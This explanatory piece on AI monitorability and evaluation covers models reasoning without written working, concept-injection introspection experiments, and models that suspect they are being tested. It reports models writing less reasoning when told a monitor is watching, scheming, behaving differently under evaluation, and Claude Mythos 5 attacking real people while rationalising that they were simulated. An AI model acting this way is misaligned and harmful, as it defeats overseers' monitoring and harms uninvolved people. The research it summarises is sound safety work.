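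Better models need less written working to solve the same problem. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report from AISI, found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Written working that those models needed may therefore be optional for GPT-6 Astra, and evidence that their reasoning was faithful doesn't automatically apply to it. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for behaviour that requires long reasoning.

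### Planting a concept

The hint experiments plant a cause in the prompt, but Anthropic researchers have also planted one inside the model to test whether it can report on its own activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded a model's activations on a prompt about a particular word, then subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern for that concept. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected one.

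A reply counted as a hit only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and did so before the model had used the word. The last condition matters because a model that has already written about bread could work out from its own text that someone had injected "bread".

Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, correctly reported injections about 20% of the time and raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would still have about a 5% chance of raising none in 100 trials. With 3% as a cautious upper limit, a correct report is at least six or seven times as likely with an injection as without. A report of nothing unusual is much weaker evidence that there was no injection, since the model missed most injections. After one injection of "ocean", it denied detecting anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and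 undisturbed".

The 20% rate comes from the best layer and strength Lindsey tried, so some of it could be luck. A variant of the prompt gave 18% in 50 trials, which suggests that picking the best settings didn't inflate the rate much.

Lindsey designed that variant to test another explanation. The injected pattern might make the model more likely to talk about the concept, and claiming to detect a thought would give it a way to do so. The new prompt therefore invited the model to discuss any concept if it detected nothing. Lindsey also checked whether the injections simply made the model say "yes" more often, and found that they didn't on unrelated questions that it would normally answer "no".

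Other researchers are less convinced. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites work in which injections did push models towards "yes" and models detected an injection far more reliably than they identified it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes Lederman and Mahowald's argument that a model detects something odd and then often guesses a common word.

Guessing common words can't explain Opus 4.1's correct answers, because Lindsey chose the 50 words at random. But naming the concept may not require introspection either. Injecting the pattern for "bread" makes a model more likely to write "bread", so once the model has reported a thought and has to say what it is about, the injection itself can supply the word. The report that a thought is present is more informative, but a model could produce it by reacting to any irregularity. When Lindsey injected a strong random pattern with no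 known meaning, Opus 4.1 still reported a thought in 9 of 100 trials.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* also reports that models can't reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a change to their input. Lindsey found some ability to do this. When a pattern was injected while the model read a sentence, the model could report the injected word and still copy the sentence correctly. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because keeping a word separate from a sentence may be easier than recognising where a disturbance came from.

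Training can make detection much more reliable. *Can LLMs Introspect?* cites Rivera and Africa, who trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for this purpose and reached 95.5% detection with no false alarms. But the training may have created a special-purpose detector without improving the model's reports about anything else.

In another of Lindsey's experiments, the researchers inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense. When they asked about it, the model called the word an accident. They then injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activations from before that reply, and the model accepted the word as intended. The model's account therefore depended on its earlier activations and not just on the text, but the researchers could make it claim an intention they had planted.

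Reporting a single word is also very different from describing a procedure. Lindsey requires a self-report to be accurate and to depend on the state it describes. A model might carry the 1 when it adds, but report doing so only because its training data describes addition that way. Its report would be accurate, but it would have been the same if the model had added differently. Researchers could test this by forcing a model to switch between two methods of adding and checking whether its description changes too.

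### When a model suspects a test

A model's behaviour in a test is useful evidence only if the model behaves similarly elsewhere. Nicholas Williams knew that he was painting his chandeliers for Stork's research, so he may have taken more care over them. Language models often write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. In a pre-release test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. 凤凰网 reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

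The 96% figure measures how often the model raised the possibility that it was being tested, not how often it believed this. The model might raise the possibility just as often in ordinary work, so the figure doesn't show that the model can tell tests from real use. It also doesn't show that the suspicion changed what the model did.

An example with invented numbers shows why that last distinction matters. Suppose a model concludes that it is being tested in 96% of tests and 20% of real tasks. It breaks a rule 1% of the time when it thinks it is being tested and 10% of the time otherwise. It would then break the rule in about 1.4% of tests but 8.2% of real tasks, so the tests would greatly understate the real rate. If it broke the rule 1% of the time regardless of what it believed, the tests would give the right rate no matter how often it recognized them.

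As cheema explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a model can be aware of evaluations and still behave consistently. The post examines Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, in which an investigator with tools for reading the model's activations reviewed each transcript. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge found that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. This figure is closer to a measure of changed behaviour than AISI's 96%. But it doesn't show what the model would otherwise have chosen, and cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

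OpenAI compared agents that had been told a monitor was watching with agents that hadn't. According to 凤凰网, those told wrote noticeably less reasoning, but this doesn't show that they also behaved better. *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights september 25*, a research summary, describes a training method that substantially reduced scheming, though part of the improvement reflected the models' awareness of being tested.

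A model's statements about whether it is being tested are also testimony, and they can be wrong. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

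A mistaken belief that the people were simulated could explain an attack, but it is hard to reconcile with those direct answers. The reasoning about simulation may have been a justification rather than the cause of the decision. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because a model may behave well only when it suspects a test.

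XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports a disagreement of this kind. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. More tests of the same sort can't settle this, since good results would be expected in either case. Researchers could look for the pattern in a model's activations that represents being in a test, weaken it in some runs, and compare the model's behavior. If the newer models behaved just as well with the pattern weakened, improved training would be the better explanation.
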